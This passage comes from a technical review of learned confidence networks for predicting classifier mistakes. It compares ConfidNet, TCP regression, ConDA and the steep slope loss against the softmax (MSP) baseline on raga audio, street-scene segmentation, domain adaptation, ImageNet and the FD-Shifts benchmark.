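A confidence network learns where a classifier fails on particular data, and what it learns may not hold for other data. Singh and colleagues tested this with Saraga, a separate collection of Indian classical recordings made under different conditions. They left the raga classifier unchanged and first applied the confidence network trained on PIM directly, then fine-tuned that network on some of the labelled Saraga data.

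| Score on Saraga | AUPR-Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.39% | 80.61% |
| "reg" | 80.14% | 88.56% |
| Margin target, trained on PIM only | 40.16% | 62.61% |
| The same, fine-tuned on 5% | 97.90% | 98.21% |
| The same, fine-tuned on 10% | 97.28% | 98.78% |
| The same, fine-tuned on 20% | 97.92% | 98.60% |
| The same, fine-tuned on 40% | 98.77% | 99.36% |

Without fine-tuning, the head does much worse than MSP on the new source, where MSP's AUROC is only three points lower than on PIM. MSP is therefore the safer choice here for someone with no labelled data from that source.

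Singh and colleagues describe the "reg" row only as plain regression and don't name its target or training data. If that head trained on PIM, it transferred far better than the one with balanced batches, which would be strong evidence against the balancing. If it trained on Saraga, its result doesn't test transfer. The paper states that every row uses the same test set, and the false-positive rates are mostly consistent with this, since all except the 52.83% for "reg" are multiples of 0.125, up to rounding.

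The jump to 97.90% with 5% of the labels is surprising, since it puts the head above its own result on PIM. Shared recordings could again be the reason. According to Singh and Arora, Saraga has 108 recordings totaling 43.6 hours, or about 48 chunks per recording. If the 5% is a random sample of chunks, more than 90% of the recordings would have at least one chunk in it. The head could then learn which recordings the classifier gets wrong and score well on their remaining chunks. A split by recording would show how much of the gain remains on recordings the head wasn't trained on.

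Lafon and colleagues found a milder version of the same weakness in images. They trained ViLU on CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, and tested it on 12 other datasets. In this experiment they also gave it CLIP's top probability as an input, which they found improved transfer. Its FPR at 95% TPR averaged 68.6%, against 70.5% for the top probability alone and 89.1% for the ConfidNet-style baseline. Their figures show that ViLU did worse than the top probability on four of the datasets, by more than 10 points on a dataset of car models, although they write that it outperforms the top probability on all 12.

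After training on ImageNet, ViLU had a rate of 73.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same thousand classes. This was slightly worse than the top probability's 70.9%. Fine-tuning on five labelled drawings per class, about 5,000 in all, lowered ViLU's rate to 54.4%. Fine-tuning the ConfidNet-style baseline on the same drawings lowered its rate from 86.6% to 72.3%, still worse than the top probability, which needs no training.

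## Segmentation and domain adaptation

A confidence network often has too few errors to learn from, and what it learns may not hold for data from a new source. Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, should ease the shortage because each pixel is a training example. Domain adaptation always involves a new source. In the version Corbière and colleagues studied, a network learns from labelled computer-game images and then has to work on images of real streets, for which it has no labels.

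### From one score to a confidence map

A segmentation network outputs class probabilities for every pixel, so MSP and TCP are defined for each pixel just as they are for a whole image.

The original ConfidNet head feeds one list of features per image through dense layers. A segmentation network has a separate list for each location in a grid, so Corbière and colleagues replaced the dense layers with 1×1 convolutions, which apply the same weights at every location. A 1×1 convolution from 64 features to 400 has 64 × 400 weights, as many as the equivalent dense layer, whatever the image size. The head outputs a confidence map with one value between 0 and 1 per pixel, and is trained to match the map of TCP values.

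A 1×1 convolution doesn't combine information from neighbouring locations. The head can still use some context, because the encoder's earlier layers have already mixed each location's features with those around it.

### The CamVid comparison

CamVid consists of frames from videos filmed from a moving car. The usual version, as *ComBiNet* (2021) describes it, has 367 training frames, 101 validation frames and 233 test frames of 480×360 pixels. Corbière and colleagues trained SegNet, a standard segmentation network, and compared confidence scores for its pixels in a single run:

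| Score | AUPR-Error | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.53% | 84.42% | 63.87% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.35% | 84.58% | 62.95% |
| ConfidNet | 50.51% | 85.02% | 61.52% |

ConfidNet has the best result on all three metrics by a small margin, though the ratio target did slightly better. Dropout achieves about two fifths of ConfidNet's gain in AUPR-Error and is much slower. Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet is as fast as the segmentation network.

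Trust Score did far worse, with an AUPR-Error of 20.42%. Its search for neighbours among the training pixels was so slow that the researchers gave it only a small random sample of pixels from each image. The result mainly shows that the method doesn't scale to segmentation.

The paper also illustrates the method with maps of one CamVid scene. ConfidNet's map marks the wrongly labelled areas a little more clearly than MSP's, and its AUPR-Error for the scene is 55.53%, against 54.69% for MSP. That difference is less than half the average gain, so the example doesn't exaggerate the method's benefit.

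### Millions of pixels, far fewer independent examples

Training ConfidNet on held-out frames instead of SegNet's 367 training frames barely changed AUPR-Error, which was 50.15% rather than 50.28%. On MNIST, the same change lowered it by 24 points for the one-hidden-layer classifier. The choice of data probably mattered less here because the training frames contain many more errors. They have about 63 million pixels, so if SegNet mislabelled only 1% of them, ConfidNet would have more than 600,000 errors to learn from, compared with roughly 590 on CIFAR-10.

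CamVid's many errors didn't give ConfidNet a larger advantage over MSP. In the single-run results from 2019, ConfidNet's AUROC gain was 0.60 points on CamVid, 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CIFAR-100. If the number of errors were the main limit on ConfidNet's advantage, the gain should have been larger on CamVid.

One reason may be that the pixels are far from independent. If the network mistakes a bus for a truck, thousands of pixels are wrong because of one mistake, and the same bus may appear in the next frame. A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the effect. If each frame has m pixels and the correlation between two pixels in the same frame is ρ, then n pixels give as precise an average as

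n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A frame has 172,800 pixels, so even a correlation of 0.01 would make it worth only about 100 independent pixels, and the whole test set about 23,000. The true correlation may well be higher, and frames from the same video also resemble each other.

This affects both training and evaluation. The 63 million pixels used to train the head come from only 367 frames of street scenes, so it can still overfit to particular buses and buildings. A confidence interval for the 0.60-point gain would have to come from resampling whole frames, or better, whole videos, because resampling single pixels would make almost any difference look significant.

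Averaging over pixels also gives large regions more weight. *ComBiNet* found that roads and sky were the easiest classes on CamVid and fences and signs the hardest. A confidence network can improve its AUROC just by giving lower scores to predictions of "fence". That is a real gain, but it might do little to reveal a missed pedestrian, who covers few pixels.

Some later error detectors for segmentation do not keep the segmentation network frozen. *FSNet* (2021) trains it jointly with the failure detector, so the segmentation had to be checked to confirm it was still about as accurate as a separately trained network's. *FSNet* also tests the detector on 2,000 street images from two other datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary. The CamVid comparison, by contrast, takes its training and test frames from the same collection.

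### Why self-training needs a confidence score

Labelling street photographs pixel by pixel is slow and expensive, and labelling images from a computer game is much cheaper. The usual benchmark therefore uses 24,966 labelled images from Grand Theft Auto V (the GTA5 dataset) as the source domain and Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs with the same 19 classes, as the target domain. The network may train on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images but not their labels, which makes this unsupervised domain adaptation. It is then tested on the 500 Cityscapes validation images.

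The benchmark's metric is mean intersection over union (mean IoU). For one class, IoU is the number of pixels that have the class in both the prediction and the true labels, divided by the number that have it in at least one of them. For example, if 100 pixels show pedestrians and the network labels 80 pixels "pedestrian", 60 of them correctly, then 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels have the class in at least one of the two, and the IoU is 60/120, or 50%. Mean IoU averages this over the classes, so trains count as much as roads despite covering far fewer pixels.

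In self-training, a network's own predictions on target images serve as labels for further training. These are called pseudo-labels. Corbière and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Train a segmentation network with some existing adaptation method.
2. Run it on the target training images and keep some of its predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network from scratch with the same adaptation method, adding the pseudo-labels as extra supervision.
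4. Optionally, return to step 2 with the new network.

Step 2 needs a confidence score because a wrong pseudo-label trains the new network to repeat the old one's mistake. Keeping only the most confident predictions reduces such mistakes but leaves mostly easy pixels. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) criticizes this practice for limiting how much of the target domain's variety the network learns from. A score that ranks predictions better would allow more pixels to be kept at the same error rate.

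### How ConDA trains its confidence network

ConDA is the version of ConfidNet that Corbière and colleagues built for step 2. They used AdvEnt, an adaptation method from 2019, for step 1. AdvEnt trains the segmentation network against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish source images from target images by the entropy of the predictions at each pixel. The segmentation network learns to produce similar entropy maps for both.

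This may make MSP a worse predictor of errors. A network is normally less certain on unfamiliar images, and AdvEnt reduces that uncertainty through training whether or not the predictions are right. The AdvEnt network is therefore a favourable test case for a learned confidence score.

TCP requires labels, so the confidence network can regress it only on source images. The loss is the squared difference between its confidence map C(x) and the TCP map, summed over pixels and averaged over the N_s source images:

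L_conf = (1/N_s) Σ_source ‖C(x) − TCP(x)‖²

GTA5 provides plenty of training examples, with about 50 billion labelled pixels. The difficulty is that the confidence network learns where the segmentation network fails on game images and then has to predict its failures on photographs. In the raga and CLIP experiments, confidence networks applied to new data in this way often did worse than MSP.

ConDA's answer is a discriminator of its own, which receives only a confidence map and outputs D, the probability that the map belongs to a source image. It minimizes

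L_D = −(1/N_s) Σ_source log D(C(x)) − (1/N_t) Σ_target log(1 − D(C(x)))

where N_t is the number of target images. The confidence network minimizes

L_C = L_conf − (λ/N_t) Σ_target log D(C(x))

where λ sets the weight of the adversarial term. The two networks take turns to train.

Suppose the discriminator gives a target image's confidence map a 0.1 probability of being from the source. The discriminator's loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11, while the confidence network's penalty is −λ log 0.1, or 2.30λ. If the confidence network changes the map until the discriminator can't distinguish it from a source map, D rises to 0.5 and the penalty falls to 0.69λ. The adversarial term in L_C involves only target images, and the regression loss keeps the source maps close to the real TCP values. Corbière and colleagues report that the adversarial loss also made training more stable.

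The segmentation network makes more mistakes on target images than on source images, so accurate confidence maps for the two domains should look different. The adversarial loss pushes target maps to resemble source maps, which probably makes the scores too high overall, and it doesn't ensure that the confidence score ranks the pixels correctly. The discriminator doesn't take the image as input, so a map can look realistic and still mark the wrong pixels. The loss is plausible as a regularizer, but experiments are needed to show whether it improves the ranking.

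ConDA also has a larger head, because street scenes contain the same kinds of object at very different sizes. Several 3×3 atrous convolutions run side by side on the feature map from the encoder, which stays frozen. An atrous convolution leaves gaps between the locations it samples, so its nine weights can span a wide area, such as 13×13 locations with a spacing of 6. Four ordinary 3×3 convolutions follow each branch. The head then adds the branches together, enlarges the result to the image's size and applies a sigmoid.

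### Results from GTA5 to Cityscapes

The table combines the main comparison with the ablation, in which Corbière and colleagues removed parts of ConDA. All the methods use DeepLabv2, a standard segmentation architecture at the time.

| Method | Score that selects pseudo-labels | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| AdvEnt | no self-training | 45.5% |
| BDL | MSP | 48.5% |
| ESL | entropy | 48.6% |
| ConfidNet with 1×1 convolutions | learned TCP | 47.6% |
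| With the multi-scale head | learned TCP | 48.5% |
| With the adversarial loss | learned TCP | 49.0% |
| ConDA (both additions) | learned TCP | 49.9% |

ConDA scores 4.4 points higher than AdvEnt, the method it builds on, and 1.3 points higher than ESL, the best earlier self-training method in the comparison. Corbière and colleagues also report the best results at the time on two benchmarks that use another synthetic dataset, SYNTHIA, as the source.

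According to the table, the adversarial loss adds 1.4 points with either head, and the multi-scale head adds 0.9 with or without the adversarial loss. The paper's text gives smaller gains for the final step, which would fit a score of 49.3% for the full method. But the scores for the 19 classes average 49.9%, so the table is more likely right.

Plain TCP regression raises AdvEnt by only 2.1 points and falls short of both BDL and ESL, which select pseudo-labels without a trained confidence network. The base models differ, so this doesn't prove that MSP or entropy selects better labels. BDL, for instance, also trains a network that translates images from one domain to the other. The ablation lacks the most useful control, which would be the same AdvEnt network self-trained on labels chosen by MSP. The 4.4-point gain therefore combines the effects of self-training and the confidence score.

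The gains are also uneven across classes. IoU on sidewalk rises from 33.1% with AdvEnt to 56.9% with ConDA, and sidewalk, wall and sky account for more than half of the total improvement. Sidewalk also accounts for over half of ConDA's lead over ESL, and ESL is better on eight of the 19 classes. On trains, ConDA scores 0.0%, down from 1.7% with AdvEnt. CBST, an earlier self-training method that balances the classes among its pseudo-labels, has a lower mean IoU of 45.9% but scores 16.0% on trains.

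Using a single threshold for all classes could explain why the "train" class was lost. If the confidence of every "train" prediction is below the threshold, none becomes a pseudo-label, and the next network gets no real examples of the class. Ranking all the pixels more accurately doesn't solve this, and may make it worse if the confidence network correctly learns that "train" predictions are usually wrong.

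The most direct evidence for ConDA's confidence score is a curve of pseudo-label accuracy. Self-training ignores the labels of the Cityscapes training images, but the researchers used them to count how many of the selected pseudo-labels were correct. ConDA's selection was more accurate than MSP's at all coverage levels. In example images, the two scores kept about the same number of correct pixels, but ConDA's kept far fewer wrong ones.

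The curve compares two scores on the same target images, unlike the comparison with BDL and ESL, so it shows that the confidence score improved on MSP after a change of domain. But the curve is for the full ConDA, with its adversarial loss and larger head. It doesn't show whether plain TCP regression would have beaten MSP, or whether a network with the same additions would have done as well if trained to predict correctness instead of TCP.

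### Mean IoU as a test of a confidence score

Mean IoU measures what users of domain adaptation care about, so ConDA's result is good evidence that its pseudo-labels were useful. It is much weaker evidence about the training target, because a pseudo-label's usefulness depends on more than whether it is correct. A thousand correct labels in the middle of a road may improve the new network less than fifty on a distant bicycle, so the score that selects more accurate labels may not produce the better network.

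Mean IoU can also be fairly insensitive to the confidence score. In a related task, *TC-ADA* (2026) chooses a few target images for people to label. Adding uncertainty, entropy or confidence to its selection rule changed mean IoU by an average of only −0.13, 0.01 and 0.07 points, respectively, over four adaptation benchmarks.

Small differences between published results are unreliable as well. When Cheon and colleagues reran earlier methods on this benchmark, MIC scored 75.2% instead of the published 75.9%, DAFormer 66.7% instead of 68.3%, and DACS 55.9% instead of 52.1%. ConDA's lead of 1.3 points over ESL is smaller than two of these three discrepancies. Repeated runs of a single system can vary much less. Three runs of *TC-ADA* with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.11 points on GTA5 to Cityscapes. If AdvEnt's training is similarly stable, the steps of 0.9 and 1.4 points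 in the ablation are probably real.

A cleaner test of TCP would change only the training target and keep the same base network, head, adversarial loss and number of pseudo-labels per class. It would measure both the accuracy of the selected labels and the final mean IoU over several runs.

### The benchmark since ConDA

Scores on GTA5 to Cityscapes have risen so much that ConDA's 4.4-point gain now looks small. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists 37.1% for a network trained on GTA5 with no adaptation. The other figures here are published results obtained without target labels.

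| Method | Year | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 37.1% |
| AdvEnt | 2019 | 45.5% |
| ConDA | 2020 | 49.9% |
| DACS | 2021 | 52.1% |
| DAFormer | 2022 | 68.3% |
| MIC | 2023 | 75.9% |
| Rein++ | 2025 | 78.2% |
| Cheon and colleagues | 2026 | 77.4% |

Part of the rise comes from better encoders. *Rein++* (2025) reached 78.2% with a pretrained encoder of more than a billion parameters. In *TC-ADA*, a network built on the much smaller DINOv3-B encoder reached 69.8% without adaptation, after training on GTA5 alone. That is nearly 20 points above ConDA. But training methods have improved too. Cheon and colleagues reached 65.4% with DeepLabv2, the same design ConDA used.

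Self-training has become the dominant approach, as Ou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *OMUDA*, but the recent systems covered here don't train a network to estimate confidence. Most pair a student network with a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher produces new pseudo-labels at every training step. *TC-ADA*, which follows DACS, computes the share of an image's pixels that have an MSP of at least 0.968 and multiplies the loss on all of the image's pseudo-labels by that share. If 70% of the pixels pass, every pseudo-label in the image gets a weight of 0.7, including those that didn't pass, so a better ranking of the pixels within an image would make little difference.

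*Rein++* takes its pseudo-label weighting from DAFormer. Cheon and colleagues also use the 0.968 threshold, and they use confident pixels to label whole regions outlined by the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation system. For this step they also require the top probability to exceed the next one by 0.99, as a test for low entropy. Any pixel that passes has an MSP above 0.99, so in practice the test is little more than a stricter MSP threshold.

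Ou and colleagues address the weakness behind ConDA's poor results on trains. They show that the reliability of pseudo-labels varies a lot between classes, and they weight the training loss by class to account for this. That change alone raised DAFormer's mean IoU from 68.3% to 71.2%, and its IoU on trains from 65.1% to 79.3%.

None of these papers tests a ConDA-style confidence network in a modern system, so the success of simple MSP rules doesn't show that a learned score would fail there. A practical obstacle is that TCP regression assumes a frozen classifier. A teacher that changes at every step would keep changing the TCP targets, so the confidence network would have to keep adapting.

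Labelling a few target images, where possible, seems to help more than refining the choice of pseudo-labels. In the *TC-ADA* experiments with the DINOv3-B encoder, DACS-style self-training without target labels reached 77.1%. Mixing in 46 labelled Cityscapes images raised this to 79.4%, and the full method reached 80.6%. Training on all 2,975 labelled images reached 82.5%. When the 46 images were chosen at random instead, the full method still averaged 80.1%.

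## A test on ImageNet

ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-100, with ten times as many classes and about 1.2 million training photographs. *Appendix for Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2021) gives the details of the first test of TCP regression at this scale by another group.

The test used two pretrained networks. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, cuts an image into patches of 16×16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers. Each served as the classifier and as the confidence network, which makes four pairings. The confidence network is a complete network with a single output and, unlike ConfidNet's head, doesn't use the classifier's features. It takes 1.53 milliseconds to score an image, on top of the 1.64 milliseconds the classifier needs.

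Luo and colleagues trained the confidence network in each pairing with four losses: cross-entropy on the correctness target, focal loss on the same target, squared error on TCP, and their new steep slope loss. They ran the main comparison three times and the other analyses once.

When ViT is both the classifier and the model that predicts its mistakes, the average AUROC is 51.62% for cross-entropy, 60.14% for TCP and 73.68% for the steep slope loss. Results for the other pairings are in the table.

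| Confidence network | Classifier | Classifier's accuracy | AUROC, TCP | AUROC, steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ViT | 83.90% | 60.1% | 73.7% |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 68.72% | about 67% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT | 83.90% | about 56% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 68.72% | about 62% | 68.1% |

The three approximate figures are estimated from two published measures of how far apart the scores of correct and wrong predictions lie, assuming both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped. The same calculation gives 60% for TCP in the ViT pair and comes within about a point of all four steep slope results.

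TCP beats plain cross-entropy in every pairing, but cross-entropy is never more than about five points better than guessing. TCP's AUROCs are far below the 92% and 87% that ConfidNet reached on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

ViT is better than ResNet-50 at detecting ResNet-50's mistakes because it classifies more of the images correctly, but anyone able to run ViT would use it as the classifier instead. The accuracy of 68.72% is unusually low for ResNet-50. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) lists 69.8% for ResNet-18, a much smaller network of the same family. Luo and colleagues may have prepared the images in a way that didn't suit ResNet-50.

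The reported AUPR-Error figures should be disregarded. The ViT classifier is wrong on 16.1% of the images, so a random score would have an AUPR-Error of about 16%. The reported values are 15.80% for cross-entropy and 10.26% for the steep slope loss, so the loss with the much better AUROC appears to be worse than guessing. A reversed score would explain this. In the earlier example with six predictions, a perfect score ranks both errors last. Reading that ranking from the wrong end gives precisions of 1/5 and 2/6 at the two errors, an average of 27%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing.

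### The steep slope loss

The confidence network's last layer computes z, the signed distance of an image's features from a dividing plane. A positive z means "trust this prediction". The loss first squeezes z into the range from −1 to 1:

s = z / (1 + |z|)

It then uses one curve for correct predictions and another for errors:

loss if right = exp(−α₊ s) − exp(−α₊)

loss if wrong = exp(α₋ s) − exp(−α₋)

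The first curve slopes down as z rises and the second slopes up. The constants α₊ and α₋ set how steep they are. One of the ImageNet analyses uses α₊ = 1 and α₋ = 3, which gives these losses:

| z | s | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.8 | 1.86 | 0.04 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.28 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 4.43 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 10.97 |

The loss therefore penalizes trusting an error much more than distrusting a correct prediction. Its slope matters more than its height, because training moves z in proportion to the slope. At z = 1, an error pushes z down with a slope of 3.36, while a correct prediction pushes it up with a slope of only 0.15. Under cross-entropy at the same z, the slopes are 0.73 and 0.27.

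If there are ten correct predictions for every error, the correct ones together outweigh the error under cross-entropy, by 2.7 to 0.73, so z keeps rising. Under the steep slope loss, the error outweighs the correct predictions, by 3.36 to 1.5.

The steep slope loss still trains on the correctness target, because its two curves depend only on whether the prediction was right. For inputs that the classifier gets right with probability r, the ideal output is

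s = ln(α₊ r / (α₋ (1 − r))) / (α₊ + α₋)

as long as this is between −1 and 1. It rises with r, so an ideal network would rank predictions by their chance of being right, just as with cross-entropy. The gap of 22 points between these two losses must come from how the networks train. It also means that on ImageNet a network trained on the correctness target beat one trained on TCP by 13.5 points, once the loss changed.

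### Trusting everything

Luo and colleagues blame the imbalance in the training data. Correct predictions greatly outnumber errors, so the network learns to rate nearly every prediction as trustworthy. As evidence, they report the share of errors that each confidence network detects at a fixed threshold. With ViT in both roles, that share is 0.02% for cross-entropy, 0% for TCP and 38.27% for the steep slope loss.

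The 0% for TCP is not as bad as it sounds, because an error counts as detected only if the estimated TCP is below 1/K, or 1/1,000 on ImageNet. That bound holds for oracle TCP but is a poor threshold for an estimate. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 95% of one kind of image and gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on the other 5%. The average TCP is then at least 0.02, twenty times the threshold. Even an ideal regressor would fail to detect these errors, although it would rank them near the bottom.

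The TCP network's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 60.14%. The network therefore ranks errors below correct predictions more often than not, but the ranking is weak. The threshold explains the zero but not the poor performance.

A side experiment on cross-entropy shows how little the detection rate can reveal about ranking. Luo and colleagues multiplied the loss on errors by a constant, again with ViT in both roles:

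| Weight on errors | Correct predictions trusted | Errors detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.02% | 51.62% |
| 5 | 97.86% | 2.98% | 52.09% |
| 10 | 46.04% | 55.52% | 51.48% |
| 15 | 5.06% | 94.52% | 50.77% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 99.52% | 51.53% |

The detection rate rises from almost 0% to almost 100% while the AUROC stays near 50%, because the weights move all the scores down past the threshold together. The network failed because it hardly distinguished one prediction from another, and imbalance alone doesn't explain that.

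The table also allows a rough estimate of how many errors the network had to learn from. A network that gives every input the same score crosses the threshold when the weight equals the number of correct predictions per error. The crossing is near a weight of 10, which suggests about one error in eleven training images, or more than 100,000 in all. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2019 experiments made only about 590 errors, and ConfidNet still did much better there.

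Luo and colleagues also tried a published class-balanced version of cross-entropy, which raised AUROC to 65.56% for the ViT pair and 65.63% for the ResNet pair. Its AUROC was higher than TCP's in all four pairings, although they didn't apply class balancing to TCP.

But balancing is unlikely to have caused the 14-point gain. The class-balanced loss divides each group's weight by an "effective number" of examples, (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), where n is the size of the group. With β at 0.999, as here, this is almost exactly 1,000 for any group larger than several thousand. So if the classifier made anywhere near 100,000 errors, both groups got practically the same weight. The detection rate for the ViT pair was still only 0.91%, which is consistent with this. Some other difference in the code or the training probably produced the gain. The plain cross-entropy result is therefore an unreliable baseline,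 and TCP's lead over it is weak evidence for TCP. The experiment also doesn't show whether truly balanced batches, which raised the scores so much on the raga data, would help on ImageNet.

### One pass through the training images

Luo and colleagues deliberately kept training very short, giving each confidence network a single pass through the images in batches of 40, or about 30,000 steps. ConfidNet's head had 100 passes on the small datasets. Luo and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent, where step size is proportional to the gradient, with an initial learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

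They tuned these settings to get the best results from cross-entropy and focal loss, then reused them for TCP and the steep slope loss. Networks trained at the same learning rate can still learn at different speeds. The average gradient at the network's last features was 0.0149 for the steep slope loss, 0.0068 for cross-entropy and 0.0039 for TCP, so the steep slope network probably took steps nearly four times as large as the TCP network's. Gradient size can't fully explain the results, since TCP did better than cross-entropy with a smaller gradient, but a run of TCP with a higher learning rate or more passes would have been a useful control.

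There is good reason to suspect that the TCP network had not finished learning. On most of the training set it only has to reproduce the classifier's MSP, which a second ViT has the capacity to do. If MSP ranks ImageNet predictions well, an AUROC of 60% suggests a failure of training more than a weakness in the target.

### What MSP achieves on ImageNet

Luo and colleagues' ImageNet comparison has no MSP baseline, so on its own it can't show whether any of the trained networks predicts mistakes better than MSP. They also left out Trust Score, saying that its search through 1.2 million training examples might not be feasible.

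Other groups have since measured MSP on ImageNet classifiers. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested several of the same designs, and Cattelan and Silva tested 84 classifiers.

| Classifier | Source | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Shin and Kim | 84.5% | 87.8% |
| ViT-B/16, different fine-tuning | Shin and Kim | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Cattelan and Silva | 81.1% | 85.6% |
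| ResNet-50 | Shin and Kim | 80.4% | 87.6% |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Cattelan and Silva | 85.6% | 77.3% |

The last row matters most. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers, using MSP as the confidence score. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest AUROC, 77.3%, which is still higher than every result in the steep slope experiments.

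Luo and colleagues tested different trained weights from these, so the comparison is indirect. But for TCP regression to match MSP on their ViT, MSP would have to score about 17 points lower on it than on the worst of the 523 classifiers. That is very unlikely, especially as Luo and colleagues used the original pretrained weights, and Galil and colleagues found that ViTs trained by the original recipe were among the best at ranking their own errors. A user of the ViT would almost certainly have done better with MSP than with any of the four trained networks, including the one trained with the steep slope loss. The result is less certain for their ResNet-50 because its accuracy is odd.

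This leaves open how well a fully trained ConfidNet would do on ImageNet. The ConfidNet-style baseline for CLIP scored well above 60% there but still did worse than MSP.

Strong classifiers may leave little room for improvement. Shin and Kim combine MSP with a measure of how typical an image's features are of the predicted class. Averaged over 77 sets of altered or unusual images, this raised the AUROC for ViT-B/16 only from 85.37% to 85.45%. For EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was weaker, it rose from 83.18% to 84.06%. Their method doesn't train a network to predict errors, and one that did might do better, but the results suggest that the features of the best ImageNet classifiers contain little easily found information about errors beyond MSP.

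### Stylised, adversarial and blurred images

Luo and colleagues also applied the confidence networks trained on ordinary ImageNet to altered versions of the validation images, with ViT in both roles. On stylised images, which keep the shapes but change the textures, TCP's AUROC is 57.29%. On adversarial images, altered to make a classifier fail, it is 55.81%. The blurred images come from ImageNet-C, a standard set of corruptions, at the highest of five levels of severity:

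| Blur | Classifier's accuracy | Cross-entropy | TCP | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 31.83% | 50.13% | 54.27% | 64.34% |
| Glass | 28.76% | 50.31% | 58.78% | 70.18% |
| Motion | 43.24% | 50.76% | 58.36% | 69.52% |
| Zoom | 39.68% | 54.90% | 62.47% | 70.94% |

The losses rank in the same order as on clean images. TCP averages 58.5% over the four blurs, less than two points below its result on clean images, and it scores higher on zoom blur than on clean images. This is little evidence of robustness, because TCP's score on clean images was already close to chance and could not fall much further.

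The low threshold distorts the detection rates here too. TCP detects 0.3% to 5.5% of the errors, depending on the blur, and the steep slope loss detects 37% to 66%.

MSP loses much less of its ranking ability under blur. In Shin and Kim's tests, its AUROC for ViT-B/16 averaged 85.3% over the same kinds of blur. That average covers all five levels of severity, which gives MSP an advantage in a comparison with results at the highest level alone, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points. MSP did worse on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, where its AUROC fell to 68.4% for ViT-B/16 and 55.4% for ResNet-50.

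## Independent benchmarks across datasets and distribution shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to support their critique of evaluation practices. It compares twelve confidence scores on convolutional classifiers for six datasets, and many of its test sets have a different distribution from the training data. The scores include ConfidNet and MSP, a baseline missing from the ImageNet test.

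### How FD-Shifts works

Three of the datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The other three are closer to real applications:

- iWildCam has photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras.
- CAMELYON-17 has small patches of tissue slides, which the classifier labels as tumour or no tumour.
- BREEDS has ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad groups, such as "garment" and "equipment".

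Jaeger and colleagues first tested each classifier on new images from the same source as its training data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they also applied 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. In other tests, the classes stayed the same but the images came from elsewhere, for instance tissue from a hospital missing from the training data, or garments of an unfamiliar type. Finally, they used images that belonged to none of the classifier's classes, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles, so every prediction on them was wrong. They excluded the classifier's errors on images from its known classes from these new-class tests, which meant a score only had to separate correct predictions from the new images.

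The results for most classifiers are averages over five training runs. The tumour classifier had ten runs because its results varied a lot, and BREEDS had only two. The main metric is AURC, and the appendix also lists accuracy and AUROC.

A careless reimplementation can make a method look worse than it is. Jaeger and colleagues trained ConfidNet in both of its stages, with 200 passes for the head and 20 for the fine-tuned encoder on most datasets. For CIFAR, they used VGG-13 classifiers instead of VGG-16 and blanked out random patches of the training images. They also used the last version of ConfidNet instead of the one with the best AUPR-Error on validation data, because that metric fluctuated from pass to pass with only 1,000 validation images and the last version did better on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with about 92% for the one from 2019.

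### ConfidNet beside MSP

The AURC values are again multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | AURC, MSP | AURC, ConfidNet | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos | 62.3 | 143 | 89.1% | 70.8% |
| Wildlife photos, new locations | 69.5 | 144 | 90.3% | 77.9% |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.30 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| BREEDS, unseen sub-classes | 175 | 176 | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Tumour slides | 10.1 | 5.04 | 89.2% | 95.6% |
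| Tumour slides, unseen hospitals | 143 | 132 | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 88.8 | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 92.9% | 92.9% |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they took from the literature beats softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. The results on the wildlife photos are enough to support this for ConfidNet, because its AURC there is more than twice that of MSP. A user who switched from MSP to ConfidNet would accept far more wrong predictions.

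Across the 23 test conditions, ConfidNet has a lower AURC than MSP in 10, the same in one and a higher AURC in 12. The two scores were not always computed for the same classifier, so these counts don't show that the methods perform equally well.

### Two scores on two different classifiers

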